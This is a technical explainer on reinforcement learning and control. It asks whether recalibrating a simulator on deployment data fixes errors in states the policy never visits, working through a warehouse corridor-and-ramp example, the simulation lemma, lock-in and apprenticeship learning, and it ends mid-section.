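# Can real-world interaction correct a simulator's errors in states its policy never visits?

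## Simulators, deployed policies and the states they reach

In reinforcement learning and control engineering, a simulator is a model that takes a system's state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. Robotics teams use simulators to train controllers, and retailers use them to set orders, because a simulated trial uses almost no resources, while a real one uses time, money or hardware. They usually find the behaviour that works best in the simulator and then run it in the real system. No simulator matches the real system exactly, so operators record what happens and use the records to correct the simulator. Those records cover only the states the system reached and the actions it took there. The simulator can be badly wrong about other states and actions, and ordinary operation may or may not correct those errors.

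### States, actions and policies

The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines with five parts. The first two are a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, such as the position of a vehicle, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that the system moves to state s′ after action a in state s, and they don't depend on earlier states or actions. A reward r(s, a) scores each step, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

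A policy is a rule that assigns to every state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. Its value is the expected total reward from a given starting state, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The horizon is the number of steps that matter. In a task of fixed length, this is the length of the task; under discounting, theorists use the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Planning means computing the best policy from known transition probabilities and rewards. For a task of fixed length, the computation works backwards from the last step, choosing at each state the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state.

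All this assumes that the agent (the system that chooses actions) can observe the full state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats that as a simplification of a more general problem, in which the agent receives only observations and must keep its own summary of the underlying state. Hidden variables will matter below because a simulator that omits one has an error that tuning cannot fix.

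One more definition carries most of the weight. A policy does not spend equal time everywhere, and its occupancy distribution records how often it produces each pair of state and action:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes these frequencies add up to one. A state-action pair is unvisited if d(s, a) is zero or nearly zero for the policy running in the real system. Rearranging the definition of value shows that a policy's value equals the sum of d(s, a) · r(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. A reward at a pair where d(s, a) is exactly zero therefore contributes nothing to that policy's value, however large the reward is. The distribution depends on the transition probabilities as well as the policy, so the same policy can visit different states in the simulator and in reality.

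### Hand-built simulators, learned simulators and two kinds of error

Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, write the real system and its simulator as two Markov decision processes with the same states, actions, rewards and starting state but different transition probabilities. At each state-action pair they measure the gap by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two processes give to any event. Rewards can be off too. Miscalibration here means any such difference, in transitions or in reward, at a particular state and action. (Theorists sometimes use "simulator" for something else, namely the ability to draw true samples of the real system from any state and action on request. A simulator in the present sense is fallible.)

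Some simulators are hand-built. A physics engine such as MuJoCo solves equations of motion and contact that its programmers wrote down, and a demand model predicts sales from stock and past purchases. Others are world models, which learn the dynamics from data, usually with a neural network. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces modern world models to a 2018 system by Ha and Schmidhuber, in which one network compressed images into a compact state, a second predicted how that state would change, and a controller learned inside the prediction. With a world model, engineers don't have to specify geometry, materials and physical constants for each scene, but they lose guarantees such as conservation of momentum, which a physics engine can enforce at every step. A world model reproduces regularities of its training data, and in the systems that Wang and colleagues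 survey, objects vanish, geometry drifts over long runs and the same action has different effects at different times. These errors are also harder to diagnose, because only 6 of the 163 implementations they audited let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters during a run. An engineer who suspects that the friction is wrong usually can't look up its value.

Either sort of simulator can err in its parameters or in its form. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, work with a formula that separates the two. With one adjustable parameter θ, whose true physical value is θ*, the gap between reality and simulator at input x is roughly

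gap(x) = α(x) + β(x) · (θ − θ*)

The term with β comes from using the wrong parameter value and disappears when θ equals θ*. The term α(x), which they call intrinsic discrepancy, remains even then, because the equations themselves idealise or omit something. The formula is a first-order approximation, and their method adds a term for what the approximation leaves out.

Suppose, for example, that the real drag on a vehicle is twice its speed and the simulator uses 1.5 times its speed. An accurate measurement at any one speed corrects the coefficient for all speeds. Now suppose the real drag is the square of the speed, while the simulator still allows only a multiple of speed. Measurements at speed 1 yield a coefficient of 1, so the simulator predicts a drag of 3 at speed 3, where the true drag is 9. Measurements at speed 3 yield a coefficient of 3, so it predicts a drag of 3 at speed 1, where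 the true drag is 1. The fitted coefficient therefore depends on which speeds were measured. A simulator like this is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters can make it match the real system everywhere. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) makes the general point that when calibration does not allow for wrong structure, the parameters absorb the resulting error and are often biased.

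Robotics has many examples. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) gives the example of rigid-body equations applied to a soft, compliant body, where tuning parameters may achieve little and a learned correction on top of the simulator may do better. Training across many randomly varied simulators, a popular precaution, often falls short for the same reason. *World Models* (2026) notes that the variation happens inside one physics engine, whose assumptions about contact may be false in every variant. The boundary between parameters and form is less sharp in a large neural network, because its weights can be set to imitate a very wide range of dynamics. Usually, a lack of data from the relevant states keeps the network from learning the right weights.

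### The recalibration loop

An operator with a simulator and a running system typically goes round the following loop.

1. Fit the simulator to the data in hand, such as past sales or recorded trips.
2. Compute the policy with the highest value in the fitted simulator.
3. Deploy a policy in the real system, normally the one just computed.
4. Record the states, actions, rewards and next states that result.
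5. At the next scheduled review, refit the simulator to the enlarged record (recalibration) and go back to step 2.

In the model-based methods that Chen and colleagues describe, the planner in step 2 treats the fitted model as if it were accurate. It uses a number that somebody guessed before the system started in the same way as one based on ten thousand observations.

Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study this loop for an operator who manages many similar units, such as stores or vending machines. Their simulator has the wrong form because demand depends on an unrecorded variable whose distribution can drift, while the simulator's tables omit that variable and stay constant over time. They distinguish the current policy, which the recalibrated simulator recommends, from the deployed policy, which actually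 runs. When the two coincide, the operator collects on-policy data, which contain only the outcomes of actions that the policy assigns. If a store keeps its old order size and sells out, the operator can't tell from these data whether a larger order would also have sold.

The exploration policy, which enters between steps 2 and 3, is the rule for when and how the deployed policy departs from the action that currently looks best. This rule can be as crude as adding random noise to the actions, or it can direct the policy toward states where the simulator is uncertain or untested. Either way, its purpose is coverage, which means collecting data on the state-action pairs that another, possibly better, policy would visit.

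Parikh and colleagues order the options by a budget, which limits the loss that the recalibrated simulator predicts departures from the policy will cause. With a budget of zero, the operator either keeps the original policy permanently or refits at each review using only on-policy data, which they call passive adaptation. A positive, finite budget allows an experiment, in which a sample of units takes randomly assigned actions over a window fixed in advance while the rest continue as before. With no limit, any unit may depart from the policy in any period for as long as the system runs.

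Some systems explore before attempting the task. In *Closing the Dynamics Gap through Self-Directed Robotic Interaction*, Zhang, Achenbach and colleagues (2026) told an AI agent to play pool until its simulation reproduced the table's behavior. Their system, CUE, builds a MuJoCo model from camera images, takes some generic shots, tracks the balls, and adjusts the model's physical parameters until replayed shots match the recorded ones. It then chooses new shots to test the parts of the scene that the fitted model reproduces least accurately.

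In trials that used a second MuJoCo simulator with hidden settings in place of the real table, CUE took 30 shots to reduce the error in ball position on unseen shots to an average of 0.91 cm across 25 conditions. The strongest baselines reached 3.20 cm, barely better than the 3.25 cm of an unfitted model. However, CUE started from the agent's informed guesses about the physics, while the baselines started from default settings, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing shots well. Because both simulators ran on the same engine, the errors to correct were mostly in parameter values. The real table also had small flaws in the balls and cloth that parameter tuning could not reproduce.

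### A corridor and a ramp

The rest of the discussion uses a much smaller example. A warehouse robot carries goods from one floor area to another by either a corridor or a ramp. The only state is the junction where the two routes split, and the two actions are taking the corridor and taking the ramp. Each trip takes one step, so a route's value is its average reward per trip, in points.

| Route | Real value | Simulated value at the start | Simulated value after 1,000 trips |
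|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ramp | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The simulator correctly values the corridor at 8 but underrates the ramp at 5. This is a pessimistic error because it makes a course of action look worse than it is. If the simulator had valued the ramp at 15, the error would be optimistic. The policy planned in the simulator takes the corridor because 8 is higher than 5. The robot makes a thousand trips and the operator recalibrates after each one, but the estimate for the ramp stays at 5 because no trip has produced an outcome there. Compared with the best policy, the robot has lost 2 points per trip, or 2,000 in total. Theorists call this shortfall regret, and they always measure it against a specified reference policy, usually the best one.

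The table assumes a simulator that stores a separate number for each route, a robot that always takes the route with the higher number, and a warehouse that doesn't change. Further trips can change the 5 if any of these assumptions fails.

### Three aims that need different data

An operator who wants the simulator to be "right" may mean any of three things. The least demanding is a correct estimate of the deployed policy's own value, which on-policy data are enough to provide. If the reward of a trip lies between 0 and 20 points and trips are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, implies that the mean reward of 1,000 corridor trips is within 0.86 points of the true mean with at least 95 percent probability. This bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trips. The ramp has had no trips, so the data give no such bound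 for it. In larger problems too, if the simulator is exact at every state-action pair the policy reaches, simulated runs of that policy have the same distribution as real ones, whatever the simulator's errors elsewhere.

A good policy, by contrast, depends on comparisons. The operator needs to know that the ramp is worth more than the corridor's 8 points, but not that it is worth 10. Suppose two simulators both have the corridor right. One puts the ramp at 7.5, an error of 2.5 points, and wrongly sends the robot down the corridor. The other puts the ramp at 15, an error of 5 points, and correctly sends the robot up it. Researchers call this pattern objective mismatch. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys evidence that a model's predictive accuracy often fails to correlate with the quality of the actions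 it leads to. The data that help a policy most come from pairs where a plausible correction would change the decision. The robot does not need to visit a route that could not plausibly be worth more than 3 points.

Making a simulator accurate everywhere is the most demanding goal, because it requires data from every state-action pair or a sound reason to generalize from some pairs to others. These data are slow to gather because a real robot has to travel to a state before it can try anything there, and much of the effort goes to pairs that no sensible policy would visit. The effort can still be worthwhile if the operator plans to reuse the simulator. Chen and colleagues list as an advantage of learned models that they can be used for new tasks without fresh interaction, but a new task can depend on a value that didn't matter before. If the warehouse closes its corridor next year and management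 has to choose between the ramp and a hired forklift worth 7 points a trip, the simulator's untested value of 5 for the ramp will lead them to choose the forklift wrongly.

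## Which simulator errors deployment reveals and which it hides

Deployment lets the operator check the simulator directly by comparing the reward the policy earns with the reward the simulator predicted. In the warehouse, both are 8 points a trip, even though the simulator values the ramp at half its real worth. Whether the two rewards agree depends only on how accurate the simulator is where the deployed policy goes, and a standard result called the simulation lemma makes this dependence exact.

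### The simulation lemma

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a real system with a simulator that differs from it only in its transition probabilities. A run lasts H steps, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and Rmax. For a given policy π, they assume a set of well-modelled state-action pairs with two properties.

1. At every pair in the set, the total variation distance between the real and the simulated next-state probabilities is at most ε.
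2. When π runs in the real system, it stays inside the set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − η.

Write V(π) for the policy's real value and V̂(π) for its simulated value, both meaning the expected total reward of a run. Then

|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ H² · ε · Rmax + η · H · Rmax

The bound comes from comparing a real run and a simulated run that start in the same state, with their random draws matched so that they move together as often as possible. At a well-modelled pair they move to different states with probability at most ε, so over the whole run they separate inside the set with probability at most Hε. They leave the set with probability at most η. If neither happens, both runs have the same rewards. Otherwise their total rewards differ by at most H · Rmax. Multiplying this by Hε + η gives the bound.

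In a 100-step task with rewards of at most 1 point each, if ε is 0.0001 and η is 0.01, each term contributes 1 point, so the simulated value is within 2 points of the real one. If ε rises to 0.01, the transition term alone reaches 100 points, and the bound is useless because no run can earn much more than that. The bound describes the worst case, and an actual simulator's errors often do less damage. The horizon is squared in the transition term because a wrong transition early in a run can make every later prediction start from the wrong state. Parikh and colleagues prove a similar bound that also allows for errors in the reward, and its reward term grows only in proportion to the horizon.

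Outside the well-modelled set, the simulator can predict anything without loosening the bound. An accurate value for one policy therefore carries over to another only if the other policy also stays in the set. The argument also holds if the operator computes the chance of leaving the set from simulated runs, so the operator can screen a policy that has never run in the real world. The simulator's value for that policy is reliable if its simulated runs stay among pairs that the operator has tested well, but if they leave, the lemma does not guarantee its accuracy.

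The lemma also implies that when a policy earns much less than the simulator predicted, the new data must include pairs that the simulator models badly. Suppose that in the 100-step task, with ε at 0.0001, the simulator predicts 60 points for a policy and the policy earns 40. Errors at well-modelled pairs can explain at most 1 point of the difference. Each run that leaves the set of well-modelled pairs can add at most 100 points to the gap, so at least 19 percent of runs must leave it to explain the other 19 points.

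A match between a route's predicted and actual totals is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a simulator can overrate one half of the route and underrate the other by the same amount. An operator who compares predicted and recorded transitions step by step will catch these errors, but only along the route the policy takes.

### Regret as a sum of three differences

The lemma concerns one policy at a time, whereas regret compares two. Let π* be the best policy in the real system and π̂ the best policy in the simulator, which the operator deploys. Adding and subtracting their simulated values gives

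V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The left side is the regret. The first bracket on the right is the amount by which the simulator underestimates the value of the policy that is best in reality. The middle bracket is that policy's simulated value minus the simulated value of the deployed policy, π̂. It is never positive, because π̂ has the highest simulated value. The last bracket is the amount by which the simulator overestimates the value of π̂. The table gives these values for three versions of the warehouse. In all three, the corridor is worth 8 points both in reality and in the simulator.

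| Value of the ramp | Underrating of the best policy | Simulated gap, best minus deployed | Overrating of the deployed policy | Regret per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 10, simulated 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 − 8 = −3 | 8 − 8 = 0 | 2 |
| Real 6, simulated 15 | 8 − 8 = 0 | 8 − 15 = −7 | 15 − 6 = 9 | 2 |
| Real 10, simulated 15 | 10 − 15 = −5 | 15 − 15 = 0 | 15 − 10 = 5 | 0 |

Deployment measures only how much the simulator overrates the deployed policy. The operator can look up any policy's simulated value and can learn the real value of π̂ by running it, but doesn't know which policy is π* or what its real value is. The size of the visible error is therefore a poor guide to the regret. In the table's first row, the operator sees no error and loses 2 points a trip, while in the last row, the operator sees an error of 5 points and loses nothing.

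Recalibrating the simulator on the deployed policy's data eventually stops it from overrating that policy. Any remaining regret arises because the simulator underrates the best policy by more than the deployed policy's simulated lead over it.

### Optimistic errors get tested and pessimistic ones persist

The planner picks the course of action with the highest simulated value, so it tends to pick courses that the simulator overrates and pass over those it underrates. Picking an overrated course produces the data that correct the overestimate.

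The robot immediately takes the ramp that is worth 6 but has a simulated value of 15. If the operator replaces the simulated value with the first real outcome, the robot returns to the corridor after one trip, having lost 2 points. Recalibration is usually slower because it blends the starting value with the data. If the starting value counts for as much as ten observations, the estimate after n trips is (150 + 6n)/(10 + n), which first drops below the corridor's value of 8 after 36 trips. By then the robot has lost 72 points, and it loses no more. If a ramp is worth 10 but has a simulated value of 5, the robot stays in the corridor and loses 2 points on every trip indefinitely.

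This correction happens only if the robot survives the test, which it may not if the simulator has overrated a dangerous manoeuvre. The optimistic error must also be large enough to change the plan. If the ramp is really worth 4 and the simulator puts it at 7, the robot still takes the corridor, which it rates higher still, so the error goes undetected but does no harm. The robot chooses by the total value of a whole course of action, so a pessimistic error about one part can hide an optimistic error about another. Suppose the ramp leads to a loading bay that the simulator overrates, but the simulator underrates the ramp so badly that the whole trip looks worse than the corridor. The robot then never reaches the bay, and the optimistic error about it persists.

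Two well-known maze experiments with a learning agent called Dyna-Q show both outcomes. Dyna-Q keeps a table of the next state and reward it last observed for each state and action, and plans by replaying entries from this table. It usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one.

In the blocking maze, a barrier separates the start from the goal, and for the first 1,000 steps a gap on the right gives a short path. The experimenters then close that gap and open one on the left, which gives a longer path. The agent's table is now optimistic because it still contains a way through on the right. The agent goes there, fails to get through, and corrects the table. Its cumulative reward stays flat for a while, but the agent finds the new opening well before the run ends at 3,000 steps.

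The shortcut maze reverses the change. For the first 3,000 steps, the best path goes around the left side of the barrier. A shorter path then opens on the right, while the old one stays open. The table is now pessimistic, but the old route still gives exactly the reward the table predicts. Dyna-Q never switched in the remaining 3,000 steps. More planning made discovery less likely, because the table contained no shortcut. Random actions helped little, since reaching the new gap takes a series of steps away from the preferred route. If an agent acts at random a tenth of the time and has four actions, it takes any particular unpreferred action with probability 0.025. The probability of taking five such actions in a row is about one in 100 million.

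A modified agent, Dyna-Q+, did find the shortcut. When it plans, it adds a bonus of κ√τ to the simulated reward of each action, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state and κ is a small constant. It can also plan with actions that it has never tried. The bonus for a neglected action grows until the action looks worth taking, which leads the agent to check it. Because of these checks, Dyna-Q+ lost a little of the lead it had built up over Dyna-Q during the first 3,000 steps, when there was no shortcut to find.

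Retailers face the same asymmetry. In the vending-machine fleet that Parikh and colleagues simulate, the sales records show a fall in demand, because stock is left unsold, but they don't show a rise once the machines sell out.

### Estimates that fit only the policy in use

Control theorists studied the general problem in the 1970s. They use the term *certainty equivalence* for planning as if the current estimate were true. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the first positive result to Mandl in 1974, who showed that certainty equivalence finds the true transition probabilities and achieves the best long-run reward if an identifiability condition holds. The condition is roughly that any two candidate models make different predictions whatever actions the controller takes. This is very demanding, and the warehouse violates it because a model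 with a good ramp and a model with a bad ramp make the same predictions as long as the robot takes the corridor.

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, worked out what happens without it. Their controller has a finite list of parameter values, one of which is true, and a policy for each. At every step it computes the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the value that makes the recorded data most probable, and takes the action that this value's policy prescribes. They proved that the estimate converges to some value α*, but α* need not be the true value α⁰. If φ* is the policy that belongs to α*, the two values agree only in the following sense:

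P(s′ | s, φ*(s); α*) = P(s′ | s, φ*(s); α⁰) for all states s and s′

Closed-loop transition probabilities describe how a system behaves with its controller attached. The predictions of α* can be wrong by any amount for actions that φ* does not take.

The error that survives also has a definite direction. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020) sets out the argument, which assumes that each policy on the list is the best one for its parameter value. Let J(φ, α) be the long-run average reward of policy φ when the parameter is α. Then

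best reward under α* = J(φ*, α*) = J(φ*, α⁰) ≤ best reward under α⁰

The middle equality holds because the system behaves identically under both values while φ* runs. The final estimate can therefore understate the best reward that the real system allows, but cannot overstate it. In terms of the three differences, the overrating of the deployed policy has gone and any regret left is due to pessimism. (One remedy adds a term to the likelihood that favours parameter values with a higher attainable reward.)

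Suppose we change the warehouse example so that a successful trip earns 20 points and a failed one earns nothing. Trips through the corridor succeed 40 percent of the time, so the corridor is worth 8 points on average. Three candidate models give the same success rate for the corridor, but they give 25, 50 and 75 percent for the ramp, which would make it worth 5, 10 and 15 points. The ramp's true success rate is 50 percent.

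A controller that starts with the 25 percent model, and keeps it unless another model fits the data better, takes the corridor. Every corridor trip is equally probable under all three models, so the controller never switches. A controller that starts with the 75 percent model takes the ramp, where the results can distinguish the models. After 100 ramp trips with 50 successes, the true model is about 1.8 million times as likely as the 75 percent model.

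Even so, this second controller often settles on the wrong route. If its first ramp trip fails, which happens half the time, the 25 percent model becomes the most likely of the three, and the controller switches to the corridor. Corridor trips don't help distinguish between the models, so it never returns to the ramp. Testing removes the optimistic error, but an unlucky result can replace it with a pessimistic one.

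Borkar and Varaiya (1982), in *Identification and adaptive control of Markov chains*, extended the analysis to infinitely many states and a continuous range of parameter values, and covered the case in which none of the candidate values is true. By 1987, when Milito and Cruz published *An optimization-oriented approach to the adaptive control of Markov chains*, specialists considered it well known that certainty equivalence can fall short of the best performance even in the limit. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to learned world models. The fitted model and its policy can settle into a state where the policy is the best one for the model and the data it collects agree with the model, even though a better policy exists.

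### More data of the same kind do not help

The controllers above choose among complete models, while the warehouse simulator keeps a separate estimate for each route, and only trips on that route can change it. Parikh and colleagues prove that under such a rule, a state-action pair with no observations keeps exactly the value the simulator first gave it, even after the real value has changed, which they call *lock-in*.

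They also give conditions under which the policy never tries the neglected action. This happens with a planner that compares immediate rewards if another action's initial estimate, and every value observed for that action, are above the neglected action's estimate. In the warehouse, the robot never tries the ramp as long as the corridor's outcomes stay above 5. If the corridor deteriorated to 4 points a trip, its estimate would eventually fall below 5, the robot would switch to the ramp, and the operator would discover by accident that the ramp is worth 10.

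Lock-in results from the updating rule, and a simulator whose parts share parameters can escape it. They also show a limit that comes from the data themselves. They call a quantity *identified* if the probability distribution of the records determines it, so that an unlimited supply of such records would be enough to calculate it. For a policy fixed in advance, the mean reward at a pair that the policy visits is identified, and equals the average of the outcomes recorded there. If no unit ever reaches a pair, the mean reward there is not identified, because two real systems can agree on every visited pair, differ at this one, and still generate records with the same distribution. A better estimator or a larger log cannot determine that reward without some assumption that connects unvisited pairs to visited ones.

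For the same reason, an alarm that monitors only the deployed policy's records can't distinguish a changed system from an unchanged one if both behave identically, in recorded and unrecorded variables, at every state-action pair the policy visits. Parikh and colleagues prove that any such alarm goes off equally often in both systems, so an alarm with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm has a 5 percent chance of detecting the change. The condition includes unrecorded variables because a change in one of them could later affect states the policy does visit.

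### When the loss grows with the square of time

If the policy misses the same amount of reward on every trip, its regret grows in proportion to time. Regret can grow faster if the neglected action keeps improving. Parikh and colleagues prove this with a system that has one observed state, two actions and an unrecorded variable, and their construction is easy to adapt to the warehouse.

Suppose the corridor is always worth 8 points. The ramp starts at 5, and this time the simulator has that value right. A repair crew, which stands in for the unrecorded variable, works on the ramp whenever the robot is elsewhere. The crew adds 0.01 points to the ramp's value for every corridor trip and stops as soon as the robot uses the ramp. After 300 corridor trips, the ramp has gained 3 points and equals the corridor in value.

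The simulator's best policy takes the corridor, and the corridor's outcomes match the predictions perfectly. Recalibration therefore changes nothing, whether it happens once a year or after every trip. Someone who knew about the repairs would take the corridor for the first s of N trips and the ramp for the rest. Each ramp trip would then earn 0.01 · (s − 300) points more than a corridor trip, so the total gain would be

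0.01 · (N − s) · (s − 300)

The gain is largest when s lies halfway between 300 and N, where it equals 0.01 · ((N − 300)/2)². With 1,000 trips, it is best to switch after 650. The ramp is then worth 11.5 points, and its advantage of 3.5 points on each of the remaining 350 trips adds up to 1,225. The largest gain is 7,225 points with 2,000 trips and 34,225 with 4,000. Each further doubling of N multiplies the gain by a factor closer to four. The general theorem gives the same expression for any rate of improvement D and any initial gap, minus at most D/4 because the switch has to fall on a whole trip.

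The reference policy in this comparison knows in advance when to switch, but it must still stay off the ramp during the repairs it later benefits from. Adding up the ramp's lead on each of the 1,000 corridor trips would give a larger figure, about 2,450 points, but no policy could gain that much because using the ramp stops the repairs.

The theorem describes a worst case, and few systems will meet its conditions. In this example, the ramp improves steadily throughout the period, and nothing observed in the corridor reveals the improvement. If the crew finished its work when the ramp reached 10 points, the loss would level off at 2 points a trip, and the total loss would again grow in proportion to time. In either case, the operator can limit the loss only by sending the robot up the ramp.

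### Good fit to logged data

Operators often validate a simulator by setting aside part of the log and checking how well the simulator predicts it. The trips they set aside came from the same policy as the rest, so they have the same gaps. A simulator that puts the ramp at 5 points gets the same score on corridor trips as one that puts it at 15.

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, examine this problem for digital twins, which are simulators of a particular real process, such as a patient's physiology or an aircraft's wear. They call a twin *interventionally correct* if, for every sequence of actions, it gives the true distribution of outcomes that carrying out the sequence would produce. A planner needs this property. They use a standard theorem of causal inference to show that even an infinitely large log is not enough to certify it without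 further assumptions. If some logged runs depart from a sequence of actions, the log does not determine what would have happened if every run had followed that sequence.

The log may not contain the action, or its data may be confounded because people chose actions for reasons the log omits. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look ill in ways that nobody writes down, the outcomes reflect the choice of patients as well as the drug's effect. A policy computed only from the recorded state avoids confounding, so its operator faces only the first problem, a lack of data on other actions. A simulator calibrated on older logs, from when people made the decisions, can have both problems.

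A log can be used to prove a simulator wrong, but not to certify it. Cornish and colleagues bound the average outcome of an action with a method that goes back to the econometrician Charles Manski. They assume first the worst and then the best possible outcome for every run that did something else. Suppose trips earn between 0 and 20 points, and a tenth of the trips in an old log used the ramp and earned 10 on average. If every trip had used the ramp, the average would have been at least 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and at most 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. A simulator that predicts an average of 19.5 is therefore wrong, but simulators that predict 5 or 15 both pass the test.

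The distance between these bounds, as a share of the full range, equals one minus the probability that a logged run took the action. If nobody has tried an action, the bounds span the full range, so the log cannot be used to rule out any prediction within it. The bounds can be almost as wide for a sequence of actions. If logged runs match a proposed sequence half the time at each of ten independent steps, only one run in 1,024 matches all ten, and the bounds cover 99.9 percent of the range. Cornish and colleagues narrow the bounds by considering only runs with particular intermediate observations, among which some sequences are much more common. They also prove that no method can improve on their bounds without adding assumptions.

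One such assumption is that the choice of action was random. If a coin toss had sent that tenth of the trips up the ramp, their average of 10 points would estimate the ramp's value directly, and a simulator that valued the ramp at 5 would fail the test.

### Unvisited errors that do no harm

Many errors in unvisited states are too small to make the policy choose the wrong route. Suppose the ramp is really worth 7 points and the simulator puts it at 5. The error of 2 is smaller than the corridor's simulated lead of 3, so the corridor is still the right choice.

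An operator can sometimes rule out regret from errors at unvisited pairs without leaving the simulator. The operator assigns every unvisited pair the highest value it could possibly have and plans again. If the deployed policy still comes out best, no error at an unvisited pair can be causing regret. This is because the adjusted simulator values the deployed policy accurately and never undervalues any other, so a policy that doesn't beat the deployed one there can't beat it in reality. If the only known limit on the ramp is the general maximum of 20 points, the corridor fails this check, and the operator has grounds for testing the ramp. If the ramp's length alone rules out any trip worth more than 7.5 points, the corridor passes and the operator doesn't need to test the ramp.

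An error can also be harmless because it affects only distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single reward of 20 points 50 steps away adds only about 0.1 points to the value at the start. An operator doesn't need to correct a wrong prediction of that reward unless the leading policies are nearly equal in value.

Errors that are small everywhere also do limited harm. If every state-action pair meets the simulation lemma's accuracy condition, the simulator underrates the best policy by at most H² · ε · Rmax and overrates the deployed policy by at most the same amount. The regret is then at most twice that amount, regardless of the direction of the individual errors. However, confirming that the condition holds at every pair requires data from every pair or knowledge of how the pairs are related.

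## When following the simulator's own best policy is enough

Running only the policy that looks best in the simulator fails when the simulator underrates a better one, because the operator never collects the data that would correct the error. Sometimes the operator can get the missing information without deliberate exploration. A skilled person may demonstrate the task, natural disturbances may move the system into enough states that the policy wouldn't otherwise visit, or the operator may know enough about the system to work out what reward an untried action would have produced. The operator can then deploy the simulator's best policy, refit the simulator and repeat.

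Following the simulator's best policy is appealing because exploration can destroy equipment. Abbeel and Ng's first crash with their autonomous helicopter happened while a human pilot was exploring the limits of its flight. The pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the strain tore the rotor head apart in mid-air. They also flew many dozens of policies that were the best according to their simulator, and none of these jerked the helicopter back and forth in that way.

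### Learning after a demonstration

Their method starts with a teacher, such as a human pilot, and then never explores on purpose.

1. The teacher performs the task several times, and the operator records the states, the actions and the average total reward.
2. The operator fits the simulator to all the data so far.
3. A planner computes a policy that is nearly the best in the simulator.
4. The operator runs this policy several times in the real system.
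5. If its average reward is no more than α/2 below the teacher's, the method stops. Otherwise the operator adds the new data and returns to step 2.

The operator knows the rewards in advance, so only the transitions need learning. The simulator must be either a table of transition probabilities for finitely many states and actions, or a set of equations that are linear in the action and in known features of the state. Abbeel and Ng proved that, with enough demonstrations and test runs, the method very probably ends with a policy whose value is at least the teacher's minus α, a tolerance the operator chooses. The number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, the horizon and 1/α.

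To see why, suppose that the policy in step 4 earns much less than the teacher. In the simulator it looked about as good as the teacher's policy or better, since the planner could have chosen the teacher's policy instead. The simulator's estimate for the teacher's policy is accurate, because the demonstrations cover the states that the teacher reaches, so the simulator must have overestimated the new policy's value. By the simulation lemma, the new policy must visit state-action pairs that the simulator models badly, and running it therefore supplies data on those pairs. In the 100-step task with α at 16 points, for example, at least one in 100 runs of a policy that fails the test must reach a pair whose next-state probabilities are off by more than 0.0001. Each pair needs only a limited number of observations before its estimate is accurate, so only a limited number of policies can fail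 the test.

The argument fails if later data make the simulator's estimate of the teacher's policy less accurate. This is not a serious worry in a tabular simulator, because observations of one state-action pair don't affect the estimates for others. In a linear simulator, every observation affects the same few parameters, so data from distant states could worsen the fit near the teacher's states. Abbeel and Ng rule this out by assuming that some setting of the parameters is exactly right. Any setting that mispredicts the teacher's runs fits the demonstrations worse than the true one, by a margin that grows with the number of demonstrations. The probability that later data ever offset this margin falls exponentially as the margin grows, even if an adversary picks the later states and actions.

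### What the teacher contributes

The guarantee compares the final policy with the teacher's, which may be far from the best. If a teacher in the warehouse demonstrates only the corridor, the planner also chooses the corridor, earns the same 8 points and stops immediately. The simulator's estimate for the ramp stays at 5. Suppose the teacher also makes 16 trips up the ramp, averaging 10 points, and the simulator's starting value has the weight of ten observations. The estimate for the ramp then rises to 8.1, and the robot switches to the ramp.

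The teacher doesn't have to be good at the task. The proof needs only a simulator that is accurate for at least one good policy, so a few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough, as are bad ones that happen to pass through the right states. In effect, the teacher has already done the exploring. The blog post *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* points out that if a task requires one particular series of actions, a single demonstration can replace trial and error that grows exponentially with the length of the series. With two possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are about a million possible series.

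The theorem limits how many policies fail but not how much damage one failure does, so a policy whose performance the simulator overestimates could still crash the helicopter. The group's own policies were gentle, which is encouraging, but this was observed with only one machine and one set of simulators. The polynomial in the proof shows how the number of demonstrations required grows with the problem, but it is useless as a practical estimate. For a task with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, rewards of at most 1 point and a tolerance of 1 point, it gives about 17 trillion demonstrations for 95 percent confidence.

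### When no simulator in the class is right

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that the simulator has the right form. They began with a batch method. The operator collects all the data in advance from a fixed exploration distribution ν over state-action pairs, fits the simulator once, and deploys the simulator's best policy π̂. ν might come from an expert's runs, an existing controller or random actions.

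Their bound uses a coefficient that measures how badly ν covers a policy π:

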